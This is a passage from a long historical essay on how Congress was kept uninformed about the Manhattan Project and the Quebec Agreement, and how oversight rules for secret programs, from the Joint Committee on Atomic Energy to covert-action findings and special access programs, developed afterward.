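|---|---|
| The gun bomb should be ready about August 1 without a full test | The Army Air Forces dropped it on Hiroshima on August 6 |
| The first implosion test should take place in early July | It took place on July 16 |
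| An implosion bomb should equal 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT | Groves estimated at least 15,000 to 20,000 tons |
| Implosion bombs should be ready for use from late August | The Army Air Forces dropped one on Nagasaki on August 9 |

The report also gave the project's cost. By March 31 the project had spent $1.493 billion, nearly $300 million more than the figure Patterson had given House appropriators the month before. Groves expected to spend $892 million in fiscal 1946 and a total of $2.842 billion by June 1946, with "appreciable savings" if the war ended sooner. He mentioned reviews by leading scientists and industrialists but no audit. In 1943 Truman's staff had questioned the War Department about secondhand machinery, but this time Truman "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent", to Groves's evident relief, according to Wellerstein.

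On the report's page about secrecy, Groves named the seven legislators whom Roosevelt had allowed officials to inform, so Truman could see that four of his Senate colleagues had known for ten months. Groves added that whenever citizens' questions reached Congress, the members involved had been "most cooperative" in accepting that security prevented an answer. Yet two months earlier he had sat in Taber's office while Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Stimson, who received the report before Truman did, had recorded in his own diary the threats Truman made as a senator. Truman was unlikely to be misled about his own quarrel with the War Department, but nothing in the report indicated that anyone else had objected.

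While Groves told Truman when the bombs would be ready, Stimson used his paper to ask him to think about the world after the war. Stimson called the bomb "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history" and warned that it could lead to the complete destruction of modern civilization. The United States controlled it for now, he wrote, but almost certainly could not keep that monopoly forever. Having created the weapon, the country was morally responsible for any disaster that followed. But if governments managed to control it properly, they might be able to secure world peace.

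### What was already settled and what was not

Neither man asked Truman to decide whether to use the bomb. Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". This was an overstatement, because the project had begun out of fear of Germany, but by April 1945 preparations to use the bomb were under way. The Army had organized and trained a special bomber group, and its first members were about to leave for their overseas base. The three big plants were running or nearly complete, and two bomb designs were moving toward use. Roosevelt had promised Britain that neither country would use the weapon against anyone else without the other's consent.

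Truman could have stopped any of this, but only by overruling his secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff, in the middle of a war, on a subject he had just learned about from them. Groves later described the president's part as "one of noninterference" (quoted in Wellerstein, *What You May Not Know About Truman*). Groves had reasons to play down anyone else's role, but his description fits the meeting he attended.

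Nobody had yet chosen the target cities or decided whether to warn Japan, what to tell the Soviet Union, or who would control atomic energy after the war. Groves's report recommended a select committee to consider postwar policy. A week later Stimson asked Truman to appoint one that would also advise on the use of the bomb. Stimson called it the Interim Committee because he expected Congress to want a permanent commission once the war ended.

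No member of Congress sat on the Interim Committee. Atomic Archive lists Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton (a brother of Arthur), officials from the Navy and State departments, and Byrnes, who had left the Senate in 1941. Four leading scientists advised them, including Robert Oppenheimer, head of the Los Alamos laboratory. On June 1 the committee also consulted executives from Du Pont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, whose main connection with the subject was that their companies had worked on the project. After that meeting, the committee became convinced that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in building the necessary plants. It had heard from the government's contractors on a question of national policy before any of the seven informed legislators had a say.

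The day before, over lunch, the group had rejected the idea of demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese. Its members worried that the bomb might fail, or that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane. They favored an attack without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. On June 1, according to the Nuclear Museum, Truman heard the recommendation to use the bomb and said that he could see no alternative. Stimson briefed him on the committee's views on June 6. The two men agreed that Truman should stall if the Soviets raised the subject at their coming meeting near Berlin.

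### How well Truman understood the plans

Wellerstein argues that Truman misunderstood two basic facts about the plan he was approving. Most histories assume that he understood it, which Wellerstein attributes to historians filling gaps in the evidence with what a president ought to have known.

The first misunderstanding concerned Hiroshima. At the Potsdam conference in July, Stimson urged Truman to spare Kyoto, Japan's old capital. Stimson's diary shows that he argued mainly on strategic grounds, because destroying the city might turn the Japanese toward Russia after the war. On July 25 Truman wrote in his journal that they had agreed to aim at soldiers and sailors and not women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein thinks Truman meant this, though many scholars have read it as self-deception or as a line for posterity. In Wellerstein's reading,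 Truman thought he was choosing between a city and a military base, and did not learn otherwise until August 8.

On July 24, 1945, Stimson showed Truman a telegram saying that the first bomb "of tested type" would be ready about August 6 and the second about August 24. The telegram covered only the implosion design. The gun bomb, which was untested, would be ready at nearly the same time as the first implosion bomb. A reader who missed the distinction would have expected one attack in early August and then a gap of more than two weeks. Wellerstein concludes that Truman had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki.

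This second argument is easier to challenge, because Groves's April report had described both designs and given each its own schedule. But Truman had seen that report for less than an hour, three months before. Groves also explained in it that officials returned such papers to him so that they would all be kept in one place. If he took this one back too, Truman could not have consulted it again. A later note by Truman, held in the Truman Library, places the successful July test at Los Alamos, where the laboratory was, although the test took place about 200 miles away, near Alamogordo. This may be only a slip, but it is consistent with Truman never having mastered the details.

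The argument about Hiroshima depends more on interpretation. If Stimson told Truman in June about the Interim Committee's phrase about workers' homes, Truman had reason to expect civilian deaths. Atomic Archive's summary of their June 6 meeting mentions speed, secrecy and the lack of a warning, but not the phrase. Truman also had obvious reasons to describe the target to himself as military. Wellerstein admits that most scholars disagree with him and does not claim to have settled the question.

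His broader point is stronger. He told the American Institute of Physics in an interview (Thomas 2026, *Q&A*) that he has found no evidence from the time that Truman even saw the final attack order, which Stimson and General Marshall approved. The Department of Energy states that Truman approved it. He may have done so orally, but a claim that he reviewed the order needs documentary proof. Truman's first clear intervention came on August 10, the day after Nagasaki, when he told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because he did not like killing "all those kids". The same day, Marshall wrote on a memorandum from Groves that no further atomic bomb was to be dropped on Japan without the president's express authority.

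### The problem of succession

Roosevelt had approved the money, decided which legislators could know, and given the orders that Stimson used to turn Truman away. When he died, that authority passed to Truman, who did not know what the project was. For thirteen of the 116 days between Roosevelt's death and the dropping of the first bomb, Truman had little more than Stimson's hint and Byrnes's description, while the work went ahead on Roosevelt's instructions.

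The delay probably did little harm, because Truman faced no immediate decision about the bomb and Stimson could have reached him sooner if one had arisen. A more serious weakness was that Truman depended on the project's own leaders for nearly everything he knew about it. Stimson had vouched for the program to Congress, and Groves had built it. They may have been honest with him, but he had no independent adviser who knew the subject. An incoming president can normally ask the budget office or a rival department whether a program is as good as its managers say. In April 1945 those offices had either little information about the bomb or no technical staff to judge it.

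Seven legislators knew about the bomb in 1944, but they could not inform Truman because they had promised silence and had no arrangement for passing on what they knew. Rayburn, one of the seven, saw Truman often but kept the secret from him. If the Truman Committee had examined even the roads, houses and machinery at Hanford in 1943, Truman would have become president with some knowledge of the project that did not come from Groves.

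Roosevelt had good reason to tell Truman about the project. Roosevelt was 63 and sick, the country was at war, and briefing Truman would have added little danger to a secret that officials had already shared with seven legislators and a secretary of state. Still, every additional person was a risk, and the Schwellenbach letter suggests that Truman could be careless with a secret. Vice presidents in 1945 also had few duties, and Roosevelt may have expected to live.

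Congress changed the law in 1947 to put the Speaker of the House next in line after the vice president, and in 1949 to make the vice president a member of the National Security Council, where the president discusses foreign and military policy with senior officials. A seat on the council makes it harder to leave a vice president as uninformed as Truman was, but it does not oblige a president to reveal a particular secret program there.

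## August 1945 to 1948: Disclosure, a new oversight committee and an agreement Congress had not seen

Most members of Congress learned what the project had been making when the White House announced on August 6, 1945, that an American plane had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Both chambers were in recess until September 5, so legislators who had voted for the money heard about the bomb from the radio and newspapers.

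### What the government disclosed in August

While Truman was at sea, returning from Potsdam, his acting press secretary, Eben Ayers, gave reporters a statement that officials had drafted before the trip. *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) reprints much of it. In the statement, Truman said the country had spent two billion dollars on "the greatest scientific gamble in history" and won. An appropriator who had heard Patterson's figure of $1.2 billion in February could see that the total had grown by about $800 million in less than six months, but the cost was hard to criticize when the weapon seemed likely to end the war.

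Truman also said the government would not yet reveal how it made the bombs and that he would ask Congress to create a commission to control atomic power. In a longer statement the same day, Stimson named the main sites.

Smyth's official history followed on August 12. Pry calls it a declassified primer on the project for Congress. It covered the science, the organizations involved and many of the main decisions, but Smyth left out the details of bomb design and did not cover the War Department's accounts. On August 15, according to a paper in the Department of State files, Truman ordered the departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to prevent further releases of information.

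### Why nobody investigated the hidden money

No congressional committee seems to have investigated how the War Department concealed the spending. Madigan had predicted that there would be no investigation if the bomb succeeded. Congress was willing to investigate wartime failures, and in September 1945 it set up a joint committee on the attack on Pearl Harbor. Barkley, one of the seven leaders briefed on the bomb, had proposed that committee.

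Neither party had much to gain from an inquiry. Leaders of both parties had agreed to the concealed funding, and Engel, the member most likely to demand an investigation, had toured Oak Ridge in May and come back satisfied. Harry Truman, who had been the Senate's best-known investigator of war spending, was now president.

Truman also thanked Congress for making the bomb possible, at the start of an October letter to the House Military Affairs Committee, though all but a few members had supported the bomb without knowing it. Pry thinks he was being careful about any misgivings members had over how officials had run the project. Truman then warned that many of the people who ran the plants were about to return to their normal jobs.

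The committee was considering a War Department bill to put the plants under a powerful new commission. Committee members asked whether the commission could seize property, force scientists to work for it or give secrets to other countries. Representative Charles Clason of Massachusetts asked Groves whether the bill would leave Congress "out of the picture except as regards appropriations", and Groves said yes. The bill would have made Congress's wartime position nearly permanent, although members would have known what they were funding.

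Most members who disliked the secrecy therefore fought over who would control the program next. At a 1946 hearing, by Pry's account, Groves told Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, that on atomic matters he would obey Congress over the president. This was surprising from an Army officer, but Groves had reason to please the senators who would decide the future of his plants.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

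On September 6, the day after Congress returned, Vandenberg proposed a joint committee of both chambers to study atomic energy. According to *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (Davis 2004), a Congressional Research Service report on the joint committee that was eventually created, the Senate agreed without debate, but the administration's allies in the House let the proposal die. The Senate then created its own special committee of eleven members under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, who introduced a new bill on December 20.

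The main dispute over the legislation was whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy, and floor debate in both chambers barely touched on how Congress would oversee the program. McMahon did explain in the record that Congress needed "the means of watching over" the new agency. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. It gave the program to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it.

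| What the 1946 Act provided | The wartime problem | What it left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Nine members from each chamber, with at most five of the nine from one party | Roosevelt and the War Department had chosen which legislators would know | More than 500 other members still depended on what the committee told them |
| A duty on the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" | Leaders got one briefing and had no right to another | The duty did not cover the White House, the State Department or the armed services |
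| Control of all atomic energy bills, with power to report them to both chambers | The informed leaders could help with money but had no formal way to change the program | The Commission had permanent authority to operate, so the committee had no yearly bill to pass |
| Power to hire its own experts and use the government's staff and facilities | Legislators could not check what Stimson and Bush told them | People who worked closely with the Commission might come to share its views |

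The word "currently" meant that officials could not wait until a project had succeeded to report on it. Congress also put the duty in a statute. Davis points out that the Commission might have ignored the same words in a congressional resolution, which would not have had the force of law.

The committee could also hire enough people to use what it learned. In 1946 Congress limited most standing committees to four professional and six clerical employees, but the Joint Committee set its own staff numbers and salaries and averaged about 20 staff during its existence. The Act also restored the comptroller general's access to the program's accounts, which Groves's organization had largely kept from outsiders.

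Congress may have misremembered the wartime arrangement it was replacing. The scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal suggested in 1961 that Congress modeled the new committee on an informal group of four men, the chairmen of the Appropriations and Military Affairs committees in each chamber, who had supposedly known the secret and passed the funding requests. The wartime papers do not support this, because none of the four was among the seven leaders briefed in 1944. None of those seven was on the new committee when it began work, so it did not inherit even their limited knowledge.

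Green and Rosenthal, whose study Davis draws on, describe the committee as relatively passive in 1947, 1948 and most of 1949. It generally defended the Commission against other members of Congress, especially House appropriators. Still, information now reached legislators routinely. In the public report that the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) submitted that July, the commissioners wrote that they had left out several important subjects and discussed them with the Joint Committee "at appropriate times". That wording left the timing to the Commission, which is slightly weaker than what the law required.

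By 1949 a member of Congress could do much more than Engel had achieved by threatening to give a speech. Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican who had chaired the committee, accused the Commission's chairman of "incredible mismanagement", and the committee held hearings on the charge.

But for decades the committee kept its secrets from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years when he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. According to a press report that Davis quotes, he learned only then how many atomic weapons the military had and where it kept them. He was also shocked by how close the committee had become to the agencies it oversaw. By the time Congress abolished the committee in 1977, critics saw it as a promoter of nuclear power. More legislators were informed than in 1944, which was an improvement, but the rest still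 had to take their colleagues' word.

### The Quebec Agreement

Neither the Joint Committee nor the Congress that created it knew about promises Roosevelt had already made to Britain.

American and British scientists had shared their early work on uranium, but by the start of 1943 American officials had cut back what they told the British, and cooperation had nearly stopped. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, complained to Roosevelt several times. On August 19, 1943, at a conference in Quebec, the two men signed an agreement to pool their efforts.

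In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the United States and Britain promised never to use the bomb against each other. Each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to share information about it with anyone else. Britain accepted that the American president would set the terms for any postwar commercial benefits it drew from atomic energy. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the work. Stimson, Bush and Conant were the American members.

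Roosevelt and Churchill justified the bargain partly by citing the "far greater expense" that the United States had borne. Congress had supplied that money, but no one had asked its members what they wanted in return.

Roosevelt signed the agreement on his own authority. A treaty would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and he could argue that an arrangement with an ally about a weapon under development was a matter for the commander in chief. That argument is reasonable for the war against Germany and Japan, but the promise about consent had no end date. If Congress had declared war on another country in 1946, the president would still have needed Britain's consent to use the bomb.

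Britain exercised its right in July 1945, when its representatives formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. The British government therefore had a recognized say in the decision, which the seven informed leaders of Congress did not have.

Stimson, Bush and General Marshall, who briefed Rayburn and his two colleagues on February 18, 1944, could easily have told them about the agreement. All three had seen it in draft the previous summer, and the Combined Policy Committee, which Stimson chaired, had met the day before the briefing. Groves's account of the briefing does not mention that the United States needed Britain's consent to use the bomb, and the leaders promised to help pay for it without hearing of this condition.

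### Congress legislates without the facts

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. Roosevelt told so few people about it that, after he died, American officials could not find his copy of the agreement. Someone had misfiled it, apparently because its title referred to "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project.

Truman then made his own promise, signing a short memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, on November 16, 1945. According to a later paper in the Department of State files, the three said they wanted "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy and asked the Combined Policy Committee to work out the arrangements. Patterson, by then secretary of war, had met a senior British official to discuss revising the wartime agreements, the month after he testified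 to Congress about atomic legislation.

McMahon introduced his bill five weeks after Truman signed the memorandum. Its strict controls on atomic information made most technical cooperation with Britain illegal. Truman signed the bill although it contradicted what he had told Attlee. Neither chamber had seen the earlier commitments when it voted.

It is uncertain what Congress would have done if it had known the facts. Churchill later said McMahon had told him in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. But McMahon may have been being polite, since Churchill had negotiated the agreement. Many legislators wanted to keep the bomb under American control alone, and a British veto might have led them to make the law even stricter. Either way, Congress was deciding how much to share with Britain without knowing that the president had already agreed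 to share a great deal.

### The senators find out

Officials gave the Joint Committee an oral summary of the Quebec Agreement on May 12, 1947, nine months after the Act became law and almost four years after Roosevelt signed the agreement. Republicans controlled Congress by then. Hickenlooper chaired the Joint Committee, and Vandenberg, another member, chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

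The two senators raised the matter in mid-November with Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, and James Forrestal, the secretary of defense. Forrestal wrote in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* that both senators had known about the agreement "for some time", which fits the briefing in May, though some later accounts describe Vandenberg as outraged at having just discovered it. Forrestal also wrote that the agreement required the consent of Britain and Canada, but Canada had not signed it and had no right of consent. Either he or the senators had the terms slightly wrong, an easy mistake when information passes by word of mouth.

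Lovett explained that Britain had wanted a say partly because an American atomic attack in Europe might bring reprisals against British cities. This was a serious reason, and senators could have weighed it in 1943. Lovett now wanted to drop the consent requirement and remove from the record "any other arrangements which we found embarrassing". He also wanted Britain to send most of its 3,250 tons of uranium to North America, and all three countries to look for more ore.

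Vandenberg had leverage because the administration needed his support for the Marshall Plan, its program of aid to rebuild Europe. During the conversation he asked whether he could tell people that the United States would get strategic materials in return for its money. At the end he said he was satisfied with Lovett's aims, but would have to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the talks failed. Legislators ordinarily ask such questions when they know what a program costs and what the other side has promised, and Rayburn could have asked similar ones in 1944 if Stimson had told him enough.

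Lovett told the two senators that he would discuss the negotiations with the Joint Committee in any case, and with the foreign affairs committees of both chambers if the senators approved. Less than two weeks later, officials described a narrower plan. Minutes of a meeting between the Atomic Energy Commission and its military advisers, which the human rights group ICAAD has put online, record that the State Department would inform the chairmen of the Joint Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The chairmen, Hickenlooper and Vandenberg, already knew about the negotiations.

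Before the British experts arrived for talks in December, Lovett stressed the American need for uranium to the British and Canadian ambassadors, according to Department of State records. On January 7, 1948, the three governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser understanding known as the modus vivendi. Britain gave up its right of consent, and the United States got more of the uranium. In return, the British regained some freedom over commercial uses and access to a limited range of technical information.

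Within eight months, the senators had helped to end a commitment that had stood for more than four years. But they did it in private, and Congress as a whole never voted on the old arrangement or the new one. The three governments recorded the modus vivendi in committee minutes and did not sign it as a formal agreement. The public learned the terms of the Quebec Agreement only in April 1954, when Churchill read them to the House of Commons.

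### What the secrecy kept from whom

Germany and Japan learned little about the bomb, and until late 1944 the secrecy was a sensible precaution against a German program that might have sped up.

Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, whose agents successfully penetrated the project. Yet in 1944 the project's own historians wrote that investigators had kept spies from passing on "any substantial amount of Project information". *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reported on the page containing this claim when the Department of Energy finally released it.

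The most damaging spy was probably Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Four months earlier, Engel had been unable to find out what the project was for. Truman was perhaps the only elected American official who had seen a description of the two bomb designs. Most legislators learned nearly all they knew about the science from Smyth's report. According to Pry, the report also helped the Soviet program with uranium separation.

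Fuchs had come to the United States under the cooperation that the Quebec Agreement restored. Americans at Los Alamos also passed secrets to the Soviets, so keeping the British out would not have stopped the leaks. By one account, the Soviet agent Ursula Kuczynski reported the agreement's terms to Moscow on September 4, 1943, sixteen days after the signing. That account is uncertain because it is hard to see how Fuchs, her probable source, could have learned the terms so soon. If it is true, the Soviet government knew the terms more than three and a half years before the Joint Committee did.

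The comparison is unfair to the project in one respect, because legislators did not need bomb designs. They needed to know what the bomb would cost, how likely it was to work and what the president had promised in return for help with it. A Soviet engineer could not have built a bomb from that information. Keeping Congress uninformed did reduce the risk that a careless member would talk to a newspaper, and Rayburn's encounter with the reporter shows the risk was real. But it did not protect the project from scientists who already had access and had decided to spy.

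### The case for the wartime arrangement

The arrangement has a good defense. Roosevelt had won four elections, and he personally approved the project's main decisions. The leaders of both parties in both chambers agreed to hide the money, so neither party used the secret against the other. Congress as a whole had knowingly voted for broad military accounts. In a war for national survival, giving Germany a reason to build a bomb could have done far more harm than any waste at Oak Ridge. The government revealed the project within hours of using the bomb, and a year later Congress had a permanent committee with a legal right to be kept informed.

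This is a strong argument for hiding the appropriations, at least from the public, but a much weaker one for hiding the Quebec Agreement. The leaders could consent only to what they knew about, and nobody appears to have told them that Britain would have a say over the bomb. Stimson had no security reason to leave this out, since the three House leaders already knew about the bomb itself, which was a much greater secret.

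Total war explains why Roosevelt and Churchill made the agreement in secret, but not why officials kept it from Congress for twenty months after Japan surrendered. They may have had diplomatic reasons, since the United States was proposing international control of atomic energy in 1946 and a private deal with Britain would have looked bad if it had become public. That was a reason to keep the agreement out of the newspapers, but officials could still have told McMahon's committee about it in closed session while the committee was writing the law.

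Roosevelt's election also did not settle the matter, because the agreement continued after his death. Truman inherited commitments that voters had never heard of, added one of his own, and then signed a law that conflicted with them. Much of the harm fell on Britain, which lost most of the cooperation Roosevelt had promised and decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb.

Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948, after officials had disclosed the clause to a congressional committee that did not exist during the war and one of the committee's members had found a way to pressure the administration. This weakens a possible defense of the clause, that it did no practical harm because Britain agreed to the only use the United States proposed and later gave up its right.

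## 1949 to 2026: The law on secret programs and how it has worked

The atomic program had its own oversight committee from 1946, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which Congress created in 1947, had none for almost thirty years. A few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees dealt with the agency informally. In 1949 Congress nevertheless gave the CIA a standing legal right to spend money in secret, which the Manhattan Project had never had.

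### The CIA Act and the classified annex

The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 exempted the agency from any law requiring it to publish its organization or the names, titles, salaries or number of its staff. The exemption is now in the U.S. Code section *Protection of nature of Agency's functions*. A nearby section lets the CIA spend money without regard to the ordinary laws on government expenditure. For confidential, extraordinary or emergency spending, the only accounting required is a certificate signed by the director.

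The act also let other agencies transfer money to the CIA with the budget office's approval, without limits like the War Department's 10 percent cap in 1943. After 1949, Congress could vote the CIA's money under an unrelated heading in the defense budget, and the Pentagon could lawfully pass it on.

FAS credits the Manhattan Project with setting the pattern for Cold War secrecy, including black budgets and minimal notice to Congress. That fairly describes the habits, but for the legal wording of the CIA's 1949 spending power, the agency's lawyers borrowed heavily from the laws that had funded the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime spy agency. The secretary of war's confidential fund was another precedent, but the 1949 power had no ceiling or end date.

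Congress now requires the CIA director to notify the intelligence committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees within 30 days of a "novel and significant" expenditure. The U.S. Code's *Auditing expenditures approved without vouchers* lets the comptroller general audit money that other officials spend on a certificate alone, but it leaves the CIA director's power to spend this way intact. The results of these audits go only to the president or the agency head unless a discrepancy remains unresolved.

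For the intelligence agencies as a whole, Congress now votes on funding details that the public can't read. *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on that year's bill, says the amounts are in a classified schedule, which "has the legal status of public law". The committee sends its classified annex to the president and both appropriations committees, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules.

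This improves on 1944, when a member who wondered about Expediting Production had no document to consult. But a senator who finds something troubling in the annex cannot describe it in open debate, and most senators have no cleared aide who knows the subject.

### Richardson's lawsuit and the published totals

In the late 1960s William Richardson, a taxpayer from Pennsylvania, asked the government for the CIA's accounts, citing the clause of the Constitution that requires a regular statement of public spending. The Treasury pointed him to its general published accounts, which did not show the agency's spending. So he sued, arguing that the 1949 act was unconstitutional.

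The Supreme Court never decided whether Richardson was right. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), it held by five votes to four that he had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. Richardson had argued that he could not judge candidates or follow what Congress was doing without the figures. Chief Justice Warren Burger answered that every other citizen shared this complaint, and that a federal court could hear only someone with a particular injury. He acknowledged that perhaps nobody could bring such a case, which in his view suggested that the Constitution had left the matter to Congress and the voters.

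But the agencies' budgets were secret from "most Members of Congress" as well as from the public, according to U.S. Congress' *Disclosure of Budget Information on the Intelligence Community*, a chapter of a Senate investigation published two years later. Voters could hardly hold their representatives responsible for sums that neither of them knew.

Congress argued for decades about whether to publish the total for intelligence spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* gives the two main objections. A sudden year-to-year change might alert an enemy to a new program, and officials might be unable to stop at a total once people began asking what it included. Congress twice passed resolutions in favor of disclosure, but both chambers voted several times against requiring it.

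A 2007 law required the director of national intelligence to publish the total Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA and the other agencies that serve national policymakers. The first published budget request followed in February 2011, according to *IC Budget*, a page from the director's office. The Pentagon also releases a figure for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations, although no statute requires it to.

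For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the national program, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The military program received $30.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). (The Department of Defense has also used its old name, the Department of War, since September 2025.) Together the two programs received $109 billion, up from $101.1 billion the year before.

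The requests for fiscal 2027 are much larger, totaling $131.9 billion. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives $81.9 billion, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives $50 billion.

The fear that one number would lead to many more has not come true. Each release contains a single total and a refusal to disclose anything else. The fear about sudden changes is better founded, because anyone can see that the military request is $19 billion higher than the last appropriation, though not what the extra money is for. Statecraft puts the $800 million that Congress supposedly hid for the bomb in 1944 at roughly $12 billion in today's dollars, so a project of that size could fit inside the increase. Nothing suggests that the increase contains one, but the published total could not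 rule it out.

### Findings, and the Gang of Eight

Congress began to tighten the rules on secret operations in 1974, when it barred the CIA from covert action abroad unless the president found the operation important to national security and told the relevant committees. The next year the Senate set up an investigation under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. The Church Committee documented illegal spying on Americans and plots to assassinate foreign leaders. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did so in 1977.

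The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 made those two committees the main recipients of intelligence secrets. Its requirement to keep them "fully and currently informed" came from the 1946 law that created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The act also let the president limit advance notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight.

The Reagan administration soon exposed the law's weak points. In 1985 and 1986 its officials secretly sold missiles to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua whom Congress had refused to arm. Reagan signed one finding after a shipment had taken place. In January 1986 he signed another that told the CIA's director not to inform Congress. Legislators learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them.

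Congress rewrote the law in 1991 with that affair in mind. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to put a finding in writing, or to do so within 48 hours in an emergency. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened. It must name the agencies involved and disclose whether outsiders will help fund or carry out the operation. The president must report it to both intelligence committees before the operation begins.

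In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may instead tell only the chairmen and senior minority members of the intelligence committees and the two party leaders in each chamber. He may also include other congressional leaders. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The law does not define "timely", so presidents still have some of the discretion Reagan used to delay notice.

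The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2010) reports that the House Intelligence Committee voted to replace the Gang of Eight procedure and that the executive branch threatened a veto. The compromise of October 2010 kept the procedure but made it harder to restrict a finding to the eight leaders indefinitely. The president must now give the other members of the two committees a general description of a restricted finding. After 180 days, he must either open the finding to them or tell the eight leaders in writing why he still cannot. He must also keep a record of who received the finding and when, whereas Edmondson found that the leaders of 1944 had left almost no written record.

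A modern version of the bomb project would fall under the Pentagon's rules, not the covert action rules. The statute defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American government's part in it, and building a weapon in Tennessee is research and production at home.

### Special access programs

A special access program is a classified program with tighter access limits than its classification level alone would require. The Pentagon quickly expanded its use of them in the 1980s, when it was developing stealth aircraft. In December 1987 Congress passed the main rules for overseeing them, now section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code.

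The section requires an annual report on every such program, with a description, milestones, past costs and cost estimates for each of the next several years. Under it, Groves would have had to estimate the bomb's costs every March. Another annual report must justify each new program and identify any existing ones that resemble it. In 1943, such a report might have led someone to ask why the Army needed three ways of making bomb material.

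These reports may no longer be compulsory. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs*, in a copy last checked for updates in August 2026, still includes the requirement, but an official note to the section lists both reports among those that a 2016 law ended on December 31, 2021. Unless a later law preserved them, the strongest remaining rule is one Congress added in 1990, which bars the Pentagon from starting a special access program until it has notified the defense committees and 30 days have passed.

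The secretary of defense can also waive parts of the reports, one program at a time, if he decides that including them would harm national security. Officials call such a program a waived program. The secretary must still give the missing information and his reasons to the chairman and senior minority member of each defense committee. The statute counts the armed services committee, the appropriations committee and its defense subcommittee in each chamber as defense committees, so at most twelve people receive the information, and fewer if someone holds two of those seats.

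The waiver clause covers the contents of reports and does not mention the 30-day wait. The rule is looser for nuclear weapons work, where Congress lets the administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) waive the wait and inform only the committee leaders. The NNSA, which inherited the Manhattan Project's work, can therefore start a secret program with less notice than the Army can.

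Officials might try to avoid section 119 by giving a program a different label. Congress has partly prevented this with a matching section on programs that the Pentagon protects by "alternative compensatory control measures", which are access limits slightly less strict than those for special access programs. According to PolicyRisk, a website that reproduces the Code, the law also forbids the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' existing access to classified programs. Congress put limits on the intelligence agencies' equivalent of special access programs, called controlled access programs, in 2022 and added more in December 2024.

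The table compares the main categories. An ordinary classified contract has no access limits beyond its classification level, and no general rule requires separate notice of it.

| Activity | Who must know | When | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | Before it starts | Written finding |
| Covert action under the Gang of Eight rule | Eight leaders, plus any the president adds | Before it starts, with a review every 180 days | Written finding and reasons; a general description for the other committee members |
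| Other intelligence activity | Both intelligence committees | Currently, and in advance if a planned activity is significant | In writing for significant plans and failures |
| Special access program | The defense committees | 30 days before it starts | Notice; the law gives no set form for it |
| Waived special access program | Chairmen and senior minority members of the defense committees receive the withheld details | No separate deadline for the details | The withheld information and a justification; the law does not require writing |
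| Ordinary classified contract | Armed services and appropriations committees | With the yearly budget | Budget documents and classified annexes; no separate notice |

The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* sets the rule for other intelligence activity. It contains no Gang of Eight option, but it begins by allowing "due regard" for the protection of especially sensitive matters, and officials have used those words to justify telling only a few people.

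### The surveillance program after 2001

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without the warrants that a 1978 law normally required. The White House first briefed only the leaders of the two intelligence committees and later included a few other leaders.

The program was meant to gather intelligence, so it was not covert action, and the law did not clearly permit treating it as covert action. In December 2001, less than three months after the program began, Congress tightened the rule by requiring written reports on significant planned intelligence activities, but the briefings on the program were oral.

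Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing on July 17, 2003. That day he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, that the secrecy rules prevented him from consulting staff or counsel, and that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices as proof of what he had written.

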